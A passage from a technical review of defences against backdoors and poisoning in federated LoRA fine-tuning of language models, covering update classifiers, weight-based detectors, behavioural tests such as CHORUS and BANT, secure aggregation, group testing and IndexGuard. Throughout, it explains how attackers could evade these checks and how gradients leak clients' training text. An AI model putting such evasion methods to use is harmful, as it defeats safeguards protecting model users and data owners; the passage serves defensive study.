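**Early rounds.** The classifier learns from the first ten rounds of simulated training, and its precision falls steadily as the real training continues. This happens because the shared model changes, $A$ changes with it, and the updates look less like the examples. Step-Level and Client-Level therefore stop updating client weights after round 20 of 100. A client that trained honestly until then would keep its good weight for the remaining 80 rounds, whatever it did. The falling precision may also partly explain the disagreement with Ye and colleagues,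 who looked for clusters in round 100, when the classifier would have been least reliable.

Shadow-Level avoids the decline because its second adapter is independent of the shared model. But it relies on clients to train both adapters on the same data, and the server cannot check that they do. The method will catch a client that alters only its data, but may miss one that treats the two adapters differently. The best results in the table therefore assume that attackers follow the defence's protocol.

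Tao and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew how the classifier worked. Such an attacker could train a similar classifier on the same public datasets and use it to check updates before sending them. The classifier also uses only slightly more than 1% of each update, so the attacker could put the harmful change in the rest. Avoiding the first layer's $B$ matrices might make the attack less effective, but nobody appears to have measured by how much.

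**Entirely harmful data.** In both papers, the malicious clients trained only on harmful examples. An update from a client with mostly ordinary data and a few harmful conversations should be much harder to classify, and such a client may be honest. *FedDetox* (2026) addresses clients that unknowingly hold toxic conversations. It proposes filtering individual examples on the client's device instead of judging the client as a whole. This would keep the client's useful data, but a malicious client could leave the filter off.

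### Backdoored adapters on public hubs

Researchers have similarly studied whether they can detect a backdoor in a finished adapter from its weights alone. People share LoRA adapters on public sites such as Hugging Face, and a user who downloads one doesn't know what trigger to test for.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) describe each adapter by 20 numbers. They look at one layer and compute the change $BA$ that the adapter makes to each of its four attention matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, and its singular values measure how strong each pattern is. For each of the four matrices they record:

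- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the change
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few patterns dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme

For example, singular values of 5, 1, 1 and 1 have a largest share of 0.625 and an entropy of 1.07, while four equal values have a largest share of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.39. In theory, a backdoor adds a single strong pattern because it links one trigger to one response.

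A logistic regression trained on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters classified 100 new ones, half of them backdoored, without any errors. This worked on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 3 billion parameters each. Only 1% to 5% of each backdoored adapter's training examples were poisoned. But each test included only 50 clean adapters, so a perfect result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, most alarms could be false on a site where nearly all adapters are clean.

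The detector shares several weaknesses with Safe-FedLLM's. It needs labelled examples for each model family, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know about it. The best single measure also differs between families. It was kurtosis on Llama, by a wide margin, and entropy on Gemma. The backdoors were much easier to detect in late layers than in early ones, but Safe-FedLLM examines only the first layer. The two studies covered different attacks, so both choices of layer could be right. However, the first layer is close to the input words, which adds to the suspicion that Safe-FedLLM's classifier partly recognises a dataset's style.

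*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found that this kind of result can disappear on a larger model. The adapters taught Qwen 2.5 to recognise malicious prompts, and the backdoor made it label those prompts harmless. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version, a single number separated all 30 backdoored adapters from the four clean ones by measuring how much the size of the change varies across an adapter's 196 matrices.

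On the 7-billion-parameter version, the same statistic had an AUC of only 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. None of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried exceeded 0.70. At this size, the random starting point caused more variation than the poisoning did. The backdoor shifted the statistic by about four standard deviations, measured among clean adapters, on the small model, but by only about a quarter of one on the large model.

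Measures of how much a few patterns dominate, which are central to the method of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, performed close to chance even on the small model. This is possibly because their backdoors made the model produce a fixed word that it would otherwise never write, whereas Lelle's only made it give one of its two usual answers at the wrong time, which may not need a strong new pattern. Lelle also looked at each statistic separately, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues combined 20.

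### From finished adapters to updates

Neither study tested a federation, and the differences affect detection in both directions. A finished adapter contains the result of a whole training run, which was 200 steps in Lelle's case. An update in the experiments above contains ten steps, so a backdoor would have left less of a trace. The server would also have to examine the change in the adapter since the start of the round,

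$$\Delta W = B'A' - BA,$$

where $B'$ and $A'$ are the matrices the client returns. For a rank-8 adapter, this difference can have a rank of up to 16, and its singular values need not look like those of a finished adapter. A detector trained on adapters from a public hub would probably need retraining on updates.

On the other hand, a federation removes the problem of different random starting points, which made Lelle's weight statistics fail on the larger model. All clients start the round from the same adapter, so differences between them come from their data and the randomness of a few training steps. With non-IID data those differences may be just as large, but researchers could measure this and don't seem to have done so.

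The server could more easily apply such a detector to the shared adapter after training. The published detectors worked in a similar setting, although here averaging would have diluted the backdoor and mixed it with honest clients' changes. After a positive result, the server would know not to release the model, but it would not know which client was responsible.

Lelle had more success running the adapters than inspecting their weights. The test adds various phrases to prompts and checks whether any changes the answer unusually often. A threshold set on the 1.5-billion-parameter model also flagged all nine backdoored adapters tested on the 7-billion-parameter model and a small Llama model, without flagging either of the two clean ones. However, some of the phrases resembled the trigger, which a server would not normally know.

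## Scoring clients by what their updates make the model do

The server can test how an update affects the model instead of inspecting the numbers in the update. In behavioural scoring, the server applies the update to the global model, runs the resulting model on test inputs, and turns the change in loss, refusals or other outputs into a score.

Comparing clients' matrices and testing the model's behaviour can lead to different scores. If a client doubles its $B$ matrix and halves its $A$ matrix, the product $BA$ stays the same and so does the model's behaviour, but a score that compares the matrices would register a large change. Two nearly identical updates can also differ in whether they make the model answer a dangerous request. A behavioural test would reveal this only if it included such a request.

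### Measuring the change in loss

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, proposed an early rule of this kind. The server keeps some test data and gives each update the score

$$s_k = \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta + \Delta_k) - \rho \lVert \Delta_k \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a small test batch. The last term penalises long updates, because honest clients can more easily cancel a short harmful one. With $\rho = 0.01$, an update of length 1 that lowers the loss by 0.05 scores 0.04, while one of length 3 with the same effect scores −0.04. The server drops the $b$ lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest. It draws the test batch only after the updates arrive, so attackers cannot tailor their updates to it.

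Zeno needs only one honest client, but $b$, the number of updates the server drops each round, must be at least the number of attackers. To withstand 12 attackers among 20 clients, the server must drop at least 12 updates in every round, even when nobody attacks. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and a test batch of only four images, Xie and colleagues found that Zeno trained better than Krum or the median when most clients were faulty.

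Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, turned the loss test into a trust score that carries over between rounds. In their main method, BANT, the server calculates how much each update lowers the loss on its test data, sets negative values to zero and divides by the total. It then mixes the result with the client's previous weight:

$$w_k \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,w_k + \beta\,\frac{c_k}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad c_k = \max\bigl(0,\ \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta + \Delta_k)\bigr)$$

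Suppose four clients start with 25% each, $\beta$ is 0.5, and three of them lower the loss by 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Their new weights are 42.5%, 27.5% and 17.5%. The fourth client raises the loss. Its recorded weight falls to 12.5%, but the server ignores its update in this round.

The AutoBANT variant searches for the weights that minimise the combined model's loss on the test data. The SimBANT variant compares the outputs of each client's model on that data with those of a model the server has trained.

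Molodtsov and colleagues claim that their methods work with a dishonest majority if at least one client is honest. The server can count as that client in their setup, so the main assumption is that its test examples resemble honest clients' data. Formally, the squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the average gradient may be at most $\delta_1 + \delta_2 \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L} \rVert^2$, with $\delta_2$ no more than about 1/12. An error proportional to $\delta_1$ remains regardless of the length of training or the number of test examples. FLTrust similarly relies on a root dataset instead of an honest majority.

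They tested the methods on electrocardiograms from five hospitals, each acting as a client. The server's test data were 100 recordings from a public collection outside the federation, which is more realistic than drawing them from the clients' own pool. The table gives F1 scores for detecting atrial fibrillation.

| Method | No attack | Wrong labels, 3 of 5 malicious | Reversed updates, 4 of 5 | ALIE, 2 of 5 |
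|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Zeno | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| FLTrust | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| BANT | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| AutoBANT | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| SimBANT | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

BANT and SimBANT did well throughout. AutoBANT did not, although Molodtsov and colleagues write that their methods withstand all the attacks. In the table, FLTrust did well with three malicious clients and badly with two, which doesn't fit the paper's explanation that it fails because it relies on an honest majority. The experiments included no backdoor attacks or language models.

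### Letting clients do the testing

A server's test data may leave out something that some clients know, such as Basque, so two earlier defences test models on the clients' data. In *BaFFLe* (2020), clients test the updated global model on their own examples and report whether its errors on particular classes have changed suspiciously. On two image datasets it detected every backdoor with a false positive rate below 5%. In *CrowdGuard* (2022), clients test one another's models inside sealed hardware, which protects the models and the testing code. A malicious client can still distort its own verdict by supplying manipulated test data.

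*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) extended the idea to language models trained without a server. Participants send LoRA adapters directly to their neighbours in a network, and each averages the ones it accepts with its own. Honest participants can pick up a backdoor this way and pass it on. The proposed defence, CHORUS, runs two tests on every adapter a participant receives.

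The probe test measures how readily an adapter copies a refusal from an example in its prompt. The receiver writes 30 prompts, each with three worked examples and a final request. One example pairs an instruction containing an unusual word with a refusal, and the final request contains the same word. A backdoored adapter tends to copy the refusal, even though the word is not the attacker's trigger. The receiver flags any adapter that refuses more than 25% of the time. Everyone who received that adapter then shares their results, and a majority vote decides whether to reject it. The method therefore assumes that most of each participant's neighbours are honest.

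The other test looks for a refusal the adapter has memorised. A receiver gives the adapter prompts that contain no refusals and collects the phrases it keeps repeating. It then measures the gain in each phrase's log-probability when a prompt includes the phrase as an example. The example makes a clean adapter much more likely to produce the phrase but barely affects an adapter trained to produce it. The receiver rejects the adapter if its gain is less than a tenth of the gain on the receiver's own adapter. For one attacker's refusal sentence, the gain per token was about 1.07 on the receivers' adapters and −0.08 on the attacker's, a ratio of −0.07.

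In the main experiments, one of 16 participants trained its adapter to refuse any request containing a trigger word. Each participant had three neighbours and non-IID data, and training lasted 24 rounds. The table shows how often the backdoor worked on the attacker's neighbours. The ideal defence rejects all of the attacker's adapters and no others.

| Model and data | No defence | CHORUS | Ideal defence | Honest adapters CHORUS rejected |
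|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 48.2% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 53.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 60.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

CHORUS caught the attacker in every round of every run. In the first setting, either test alone missed 8% to 10% of the attacker's adapters. In each run, CHORUS judged 72 malicious adapters and 1,008 honest ones. It wrongly rejected 4.7% of the honest ones, so about 47 of its 119 rejections were mistakes. These mistakes did little damage to the final models, whose loss on ordinary text was 1.497, compared with 1.485 under the ideal defence.

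Scores based on the updates did worse. AlignIns, which compares the signs and directions of updates, rejected 34% to 37% of honest adapters and missed 3% to 25% of the attacker's. Biswas and colleagues also tried the weight-based detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, trained on correctly labelled adapters. It caught an attacker that ignored its neighbours' adapters. When the attacker averaged those adapters into its own, as honest participants do, the detector missed it in all 22 cases. In a single run, CHORUS caught that attacker every time.

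Receivers also keep a record of each neighbour. Two rejections in a row suspend a neighbour, and three more within five rounds eject it, though it gets a new test every ten rounds. The record matters because the probe test weakens over time. The attacker's average refusal rate fell from 93% in round 3 to 47% in round 24. An adaptive attacker that knew the probe words and trained against them had refusal rates of 0% to 17% by its retest in round 15. The probe test alone would have readmitted it, but the memorisation test still rejected it. This was one run, and the attacker did not try to evade the memorisation test.

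All these backdoors caused refusals. The probe test counts refusal phrases, so it would probably miss a backdoor that made the model give bad medical advice. The memorisation test might find backdoors that produce other fixed sentences, but not one that changes the model's tone without repeating the same wording. The memorisation test might also reject an honest clinic that trains its model to decline incomplete notes with one standard sentence.

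### Retrieval consistency

Some language models look up documents before they answer, and a client with a corrupted document collection can damage a shared model without tampering with the update it sends. *A Trust-Weighted Hybrid Federated Fine-Tuning Architecture for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* proposes a trust score for this case. Every client runs the same prompts and counts how often its system retrieves each document. A client's score falls as its counts diverge from the federation's overall pattern, and a running average smooths the score over rounds. The divergence is measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two patterns are identical and highest when they have no documents in common.

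In an experiment with four clients, the one with poisoned documents got a lower score, but its weight fell only slightly. The Basque clinic would presumably retrieve different documents too. Since clients compile the counts themselves, a dishonest one could report whatever the others usually retrieve.

### Scoring and paying strangers

An open training run has to attract useful contributors as well as exclude harmful ones. Gauntlet, the system described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, bases both payment and influence on how much each participant's update improves the model. A validator, which does the server's scoring, calculates

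$$\text{LossScore}_k = \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta + \beta \Delta_k)$$

on random training text. It uses a small $\beta$ because one participant's update is noisier than an average of many.

These scores vary greatly from round to round, even when a participant's behavior doesn't change, but the ranking within a round is more stable. The validator therefore tested five random participants per round, ranked them, and updated a running rating for each with OpenSkill, a system for rating players in multiplayer games. A participant's rating rises when it ranks above the others tested in the same round, so the validator does not have to test everyone in every round.

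Participants can read each other's updates, so one could copy another's instead of training. To prevent this, the validator assigns everyone different text to train on. It then checks whether a participant's update improves the model more on the assigned text than on other text, and keeps a running average $\mu$ of the results, counting +1 for yes and −1 for no. A copier's average stays near zero. The validator also multiplies $\mu$ by 0.75 whenever a participant misses a deadline, sends a malformed update or falls more than about three steps behind, so five such failures in a row would leave 24% of the original value.

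A participant's overall score $s_k$ is its rating multiplied by $\mu$, and its share of the payment is

$$\frac{(s_k - s_{\min})^2}{\sum_j (s_j - s_{\min})^2}.$$

If three participants score 10, 6 and 2, they receive 80%, 20% and nothing. Squaring is meant to discourage people from dividing their hardware among Sybil clients. One account 8 points above the minimum contributes 64 to the sum, while two accounts each 4 points above it contribute a total of 32.

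Unlike payment, influence on the model is split equally among the 15 highest-scoring participants, and the rest get none. An attacker with two accounts in the top 15 would earn less money than with one strong account but have twice the influence, which someone trying to plant a backdoor may prefer.

The 1.2-billion-parameter run lasted 20,000 rounds and produced a model about as good as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. In simulations, Gauntlet's rating rose for a participant that used twice as much data and fell for one that was three rounds behind, but neither participant was trying to do harm.

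Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet for Covenant-72B, which they described in March 2026 as the largest collaborative training run over the internet. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, seven or eight more than the system used. The system keeps spare participants to replace any that drop out, so the difference doesn't measure the number of attackers. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, so running fake accounts that did real work would have been expensive. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama-2-70B.

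This approach would be hard to transfer to private fine-tuning. Gauntlet's validator can check for copying because it has all the training text, and participants' data are IID because they come from one public collection. A server coordinating ten hospitals doesn't have their training text, and their data are not IID.

### Triggers nobody thought to test

A behavioural test directly measures the model's behaviour only on the inputs it uses. If a trigger appears in one of 1,000 test prompts and raises the loss on that prompt by 2, the average loss rises by 0.002, which is easy to mistake for noise.

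Searching for the trigger is not practical either. CHORUS draws its probe words from a list of 10,000. Testing one adapter with every word, at 30 prompts each, would take 300,000 prompts, and testing every pair of words would take about 1.5 billion. A trigger can also be a topic or a writing style.

Biswas and colleagues instead look for a side effect of the backdoor. They tried five probe words, none of them the trigger. In the first round, the model with the attacker's adapter refused 73% to 87% of the time with IID data and 43% to 53% with non-IID data, while with honest clients' adapters it never refused more than 20% of the time. Even when the probe word was "the", the model with the attacker's adapter refused 60% of the time with IID data and 30% with non-IID data. The server's operator would need to know of a similar side effect for every kind of backdoor to be detected, and the evidence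 so far covers only refusals.

### The cost of testing every client

Testing every client's model on text takes far more arithmetic than Krum's comparisons, even in a large federation. Running Llama2-7B takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so testing 1,000 clients' models on 1,000 tokens each would take about 2,000 times as much arithmetic as comparing all their rank-8 adapters.

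Generating text adds to the computation. CHORUS made training take 3.0 to 4.1 times as long. Each receiver generated 5,280 tokens per adapter, so a server running both tests on 1,000 clients would generate about 5.3 million tokens every round. Loss tests can add much less time. BANT added 12% to the time per round in the hospital experiment, though with only five clients and a small model.

Gauntlet saves work by testing only a sample of participants each round. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator tested five participants per round but combined updates from 15, so at least ten updates entered the model without a loss test. A participant with a good rating could therefore send a harmful update with a fair chance of avoiding the test. Gauntlet also rescales all updates to the same length, but this does little against a backdoor built up gradually.

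### Useful updates can contain a backdoor

A client can improve the model and poison it at the same time. If an attacker's honest training lowers the test loss by 0.050 and its backdoor raises the loss by 0.001, the net improvement is 0.049. The attacker would rank above an honest client that lowers the loss by 0.030. Under Gauntlet, an attacker with enough computing power could be among the best-paid participants.

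The CHORUS experiments suggest that this concern is realistic. On Llama with Alpaca, the loss on ordinary text was 1.236 with no defence and 1.239 with the ideal defence, even though the undefended backdoor worked 48% of the time on the attacker's neighbours. On Qwen with the same data, the loss was again slightly lower without a defence, at 1.375 compared with 1.386. These figures describe models after averaging, so the attacker's own adapter may have looked somewhat worse, but a server that checked only the loss would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

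*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* acknowledges that malicious participants may escape detection. Covenant-72B's good results on ordinary questions can't rule this out. The backdoor experiment of Jia and colleagues likewise provides little evidence about their reputation system, because they reported the poisoned image classifier's accuracy on clean images but not how often the trigger worked.

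## Scoring clients whose updates are hidden from the server

Most trust scores require the server to inspect each client's update. But an update can reveal the text a client trained on, so some federations hide individual updates from the server. The server then can't calculate a distance, cosine similarity or test loss for any single client, and a system like FLARE can't compare a client's update with its earlier ones.

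### What updates reveal

A model's gradient depends on the words it was trained on, so a server that follows the protocol can still try to read a client's data from its update. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed text this way from a single client's update, using models that included the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The attack scored above 70% on ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words two texts share, even when the gradients contained moderate random noise.

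A client can also recover other clients' text from the combined update alone. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues recovered up to 80.2% of other clients' sentences word for word in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026). The attacker subtracts its own contribution from the combined update and looks for sentences whose gradients fit what is left. It can also subtract each sentence it finds, which makes the others easier to find. In one test, four clients each trained a 160-million-parameter model on 32 short extracts from film reviews, and the attack recovered 100 of the 128 extracts.

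The attack has several limits:

- It requires clients to train the whole model. It relies on changes to the word embeddings and other weights that LoRA normally leaves frozen.
- It works best on models whose attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel. On Mistral-7B, which has the more common sequential design, a reduced version recovered 7 of 32 sentences.
- Most of the texts had at most 16 tokens. With a limit of 96 tokens, recovery fell sharply and a third of the sentences the attack accepted were wrong, although the abstract reports 100% precision.
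- Recovery approached zero when the combined update covered a very large amount of text, and adding noise stopped exact recovery at every level tested.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. If $m_{kj}$ is the mask that clients $k$ and $j$ share, client $k$ sends

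$$y_k = \Delta_k + \sum_{j>k} m_{kj} - \sum_{j<k} m_{jk}.$$

The server adds up everything it receives, and the masks cancel. Suppose three clients have the updates 2, 5 and 4. The first two share the mask 30, the first and third share 70, and the last two share 11. They send 102, −14 and −77, which add up to 11, the sum of the original updates. Real protocols use a separate mask for every parameter and do the arithmetic modulo a large number, so that a masked value by itself looks random.

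If the third client sends a poisoned update of −400 instead of 4, the sum becomes −393. The server can detect that something is wrong but cannot identify the client responsible. It also cannot shrink an oversized update before adding it.

The masks make the protocol harder to run because a client that drops out leaves masks that do not cancel. *OLIVE* (Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) lists this among the reasons to use protected hardware instead.

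Secure aggregation still shows the server the sum of the clients' updates. Perifanis and Pavlidis show that if each client takes one plain training step, the server can calculate the gradient for their combined data without seeing any individual update. They note that this no longer works when clients take several steps. However, the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues worked equally well across 20 combinations of step count and learning rate.

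### Testing groups of clients

When individual updates are hidden, the server can still look for a malicious client by testing the summed updates of small, overlapping groups of clients. This method, called group testing, is also used to screen blood samples. If a pooled sample is negative, nobody in the pool needs an individual test.

Suppose one of seven clients is malicious. The server numbers the clients in binary from 001 to 111 and forms one group for each digit position.

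| Group | Clients | If client 5 (101) is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| First digit is 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | Bad |
| Second digit is 1 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | Good |
| Third digit is 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | Bad |

The results are 101, which is 5 in binary, so three tests identify client 5. But if clients 1 (001) and 4 (100) are both malicious, they contaminate the same two groups, and the server would wrongly accuse client 5.

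To cope with several attackers, *FedGT* places 15 clients in eight overlapping groups of four, and the server sees only the sum of each group's updates. The server tests each sum on 100 clean examples and clusters the groups by their results and parameters. It treats the best-performing cluster as free of attackers, then calculates how likely each client is to be malicious, assuming each test has a 5% chance of being wrong.

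One version of FedGT excludes every client whose probability of being malicious passes a threshold. Another estimates the number of attackers and excludes that many clients. The table shows how often an image classifier mistook horses for deer after malicious clients had swapped those labels. The server tested the groups only once, in round 5 of 30.

| Attackers among 15 | No defence | Geometric median | FedGT, threshold | FedGT, estimated number | Attackers known and removed |
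|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 5.7% | 5.4% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 17.6% | 11.1% | 4.9% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 38.4% | 25.2% | 5.3% | 18.6% | 3.7% |

The threshold version almost eliminated the attack, but it also excluded honest clients. With five attackers, its overall accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 78.1% without a defence and 80.5% when the attackers were known. The loss of accuracy was greater on non-IID images of skin lesions, where accuracy with five attackers was 54.9% with the threshold version and 60.3% without a defence.

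More attackers make it more likely that every group contains one. The design allows up to a 20% chance of this with five attackers. The server would then more likely clear some of the attackers than flag every client, because the test in *FedGT* always treats at least one group as clean. *FedGT*, however, warns that the server would flag every client.

### Testing in every round

In *Detect & Score*, Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejó (2025) repeated the group tests in every round and added up the evidence, as a reputation system would. They changed the groups between rounds because repeating the same groups did not help. If the groups in the seven-client example stayed the same, clients 1 and 4 would make client 5 look malicious every time. If the server renumbered the clients, a different client would usually come under suspicion in the next round.

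They also adapted a simpler scoring method, Quality Inference (QI). The server compares the groups in pairs, and members of the better group gain a point while members of the worse group lose one.

The table gives F1 scores for detecting attackers among 15 clients that trained on non-IID photographs from CIFAR-10. The attackers shifted all their labels by one class. The last column is for a cosine score that requires the server to see every update.

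| Attackers | FedGT, best single round | FedGT, every round | QI, every round | Cosine, updates visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.38 |

With IID data, both multi-round methods scored at least 0.96. On non-IID data, QI did better than the cosine score even though it used less information. But an F1 score of 0.72 is not very good, since a server that caught a lone attacker and wrongly flagged one honest client would score 0.67. On the skin images, the cosine score was better than QI with one or three attackers and worse with seven.

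None of these experiments used a language model or a hidden trigger, and averaging four updates would dilute any trace of a backdoor.

### The privacy cost of group tests

*FedGT* proves that no combination of its group sums reveals the sum of fewer than four clients' updates. But Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 100 of 128 extracts from the combined update of four clients, so a group of four may offer little protection if clients train the whole model.

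The proof covers only the group sums. In the seven-client example, suppose the server excludes client 5 and then requests the sum of the other six updates from the same round. The server could subtract the second group's sum from this total to get the sum of clients 1 and 4 alone. Xhemrishi and colleagues raise a similar concern about testing in every round. Late in training, a client's model barely changes between rounds, so the server might learn more by combining sums from different rounds.

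The tests add a modest amount of communication. Eight groups of four require 32 masked updates instead of 15, so a round with tests requires about twice as much communication as an ordinary one. The server can also compute the geometric median through secure aggregation, but this requires three times as much communication as an ordinary round, and it does so in every round.

### IndexGuard

IndexGuard asks clients to reveal where their adapters changed most, but not by how much. Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris (2026), in *INDEXGUARD*, presented the method at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Each client sends a list $S_i$ of the $K$ adapter parameters that changed most. The server measures how much two lists overlap:

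$$\text{overlap}_{ij} = \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{K}$$

If two clients each list four parameters and have two in common, their overlap is 0.5. The server clusters the clients by overlap and assumes that the largest cluster is honest. It flags a smaller cluster if its members are unusually similar, as in other methods that look for excessive agreement. The remaining clients then send their updates through secure aggregation.

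In the main tests, 6 of 30 clients were malicious and poisoned 5% of their examples. IndexGuard classified 98.2% to 100% of clients correctly, depending on the attack and dataset. At 98.2%, it would misclassify about one client every two rounds. Accuracy fell only to 97.2% when clients had very different proportions of each news category and to 95.4% with 100 clients. These tests did not cover differences in language or subject as large as those between the Spanish and Basque clinics.

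The method adds little time to a round. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, compiling and sending the lists took about one second of an 817-second round, and the server compared them in 6 milliseconds.

With its published settings, however, the rule would not flag the attackers in the published example. In that test, which had nine attackers among 30 clients, the average overlap was about 0.33 between attackers, 0.29 between honest clients and 0.24 between the two groups. With two clusters and the stated margin of 0.05, the rule flags the smaller cluster only if its average overlap is at least 0.10 higher than the larger one's. The difference in the example is about 0.05.

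Attackers with different triggers are harder to cluster. For this case, Dogani and colleagues use a modified rule that also flags clusters that have little in common with the largest one. It classified 90% to 100% of clients correctly, but would probably be worse for the Basque clinic. If the rule flags nothing, it still removes the cluster least like the largest one, so it excludes some clients even when nobody is attacking.

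### False lists

A malicious client can send a false list because the server never sees the update that the list describes. Dogani and colleagues tested attackers that mixed entries from an honest list into their own. With the most honest-looking lists, IndexGuard's AUC fell to 0.55, barely better than guessing. Without the defence, this attack succeeded 55% of the time after ten rounds, compared with 82% for the version easiest to detect.

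They conclude that attackers must choose between a strong attack and an inconspicuous one. But a false list does not weaken the update the client sends. An attacker could presumably train one adapter on clean data to produce the list and send a different, fully poisoned one.

To prevent false lists, they propose zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove that its list is correct without revealing the update. Their prototype took 4 seconds to create a proof and 0.9 seconds to check it, but the hidden update had only 32 numbers. If the time grew in proportion to the size of the update, creating a proof for a rank-8 adapter on Llama2-7B would take about six days. As described, the proof also does not establish that the client contributes the same update to the secure sum or that it trained on clean data.

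### What the lists still reveal

The positions of the largest changes alone can reveal private information. Kato and colleagues trained an image classifier across clients that each held photographs from 2 of 100 classes. Using only the positions of the largest 1.25% of changes, an attacker with representative data of its own identified a client's classes with about 90% accuracy. A similar attack on a medical language model might reveal which diseases a clinic treats, although adapter positions could reveal much more or much less about text.

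Dogani and colleagues suggest that clients replace each position with a code computed from a secret key they share. The codes change every round, but within a round two clients get the same code for the same position, so the server can measure overlap without knowing which parameters are involved. The server still learns which clients have similar updates. If one client gives the server the key, as a malicious client may well do, the server can decode everyone's lists.

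### Noise, encryption and protected hardware

Clients can add random noise to their updates instead of hiding them completely. Suppose two clients send rank-8 adapter updates for Llama2-7B, each of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.9. If they add noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every parameter, the noise is about twice as long as the update and the cosine similarity falls to about 0.17, far below FedGraph's threshold of 0.8.

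The ranking of clients can stay the same, though. A pair with an original cosine of 0.3 would fall to about 0.06, and random variation would change either result by less than 0.001 because the errors mostly cancel across four million parameters. A server could keep using cosines if it lowered its thresholds to account for the noise.

IndexGuard's lists are more fragile. Dogani and colleagues prove that noise is unlikely to change a list if the gap between the last parameter on it and the first one left off is large enough. For four million parameters, their bound guarantees an unchanged list with 99% probability only if that gap is at least about 13 times the noise's standard deviation. With so many parameters, the gap is usually tiny. Clients could compile their lists before adding the noise, but then the noise would not protect the lists.

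Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest that cosine scores are simple enough to calculate this way, but they calculated theirs on visible updates and did not measure the overhead of encryption. *FedGT* describes another system that reveals only the distances between updates, which is all that Multi-Krum needs. It is unclear how much private information those distances leak.

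**Protected hardware.** A server could instead decrypt and score the updates inside a trusted execution environment, so that its operator sees only the results. Any of the earlier scores could in principle run there unchanged. However, most of the machines that Kato and colleagues considered in 2022 had only about 96 megabytes of protected memory, and using more slowed the calculation considerably. Six rank-8 adapters for Llama2-7B, at four bytes per parameter, would exceed that limit.

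The operator may also be able to see which memory addresses the program uses. When clients send only their largest changes, these addresses reveal the positions of those changes, which is how the attack on the image classifier worked. Kato and colleagues designed a method of combining updates that hides the pattern of memory use. It took a few seconds for a model with a million parameters and was more than ten times faster than a general-purpose method. It protects only the addition of updates, so a server that also calculated trust scores would have to protect those calculations separately.

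## Poisoning that no single client reveals

Even a server that can inspect every update will miss some poisoning. An attacker who knows how the trust score works can send only updates that pass. Poisoned text can also reach honest clients through public datasets, in which case there is no dishonest client to detect.

### What a score accepts

Every trust score accepts some updates and rejects others. If $A$ is the set of updates it accepts and $h(u)$ is the harm that update $u$ does to the model, an attacker who knows the rule can do harm of up to

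$$\max_{u \in A} h(u)$$

with each client in each round. (If the score sets weights, the harm shrinks with the weight.) The score's success against earlier attacks does not appear in this expression. A score may reject 99% of known malicious updates and still accept a very harmful one that nobody has tried yet.

A filter based on cosine similarity can accept a wide range of updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) still uses cosine similarity as its main signal for filtering updates. Suppose an update has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the reference. Its component in the reference direction has length 0.6, and its perpendicular component has length $\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$. The perpendicular component can point in any direction perpendicular to the reference without changing the score.

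| Cosine similarity | Length in other directions |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 92% |
| 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 14% |

The server could require a higher similarity, but it would then exclude honest clients. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's sketch experiment, honest clients' average similarity to the server's update was only about 0.4, so a threshold of 0.6 would probably have excluded most of them.

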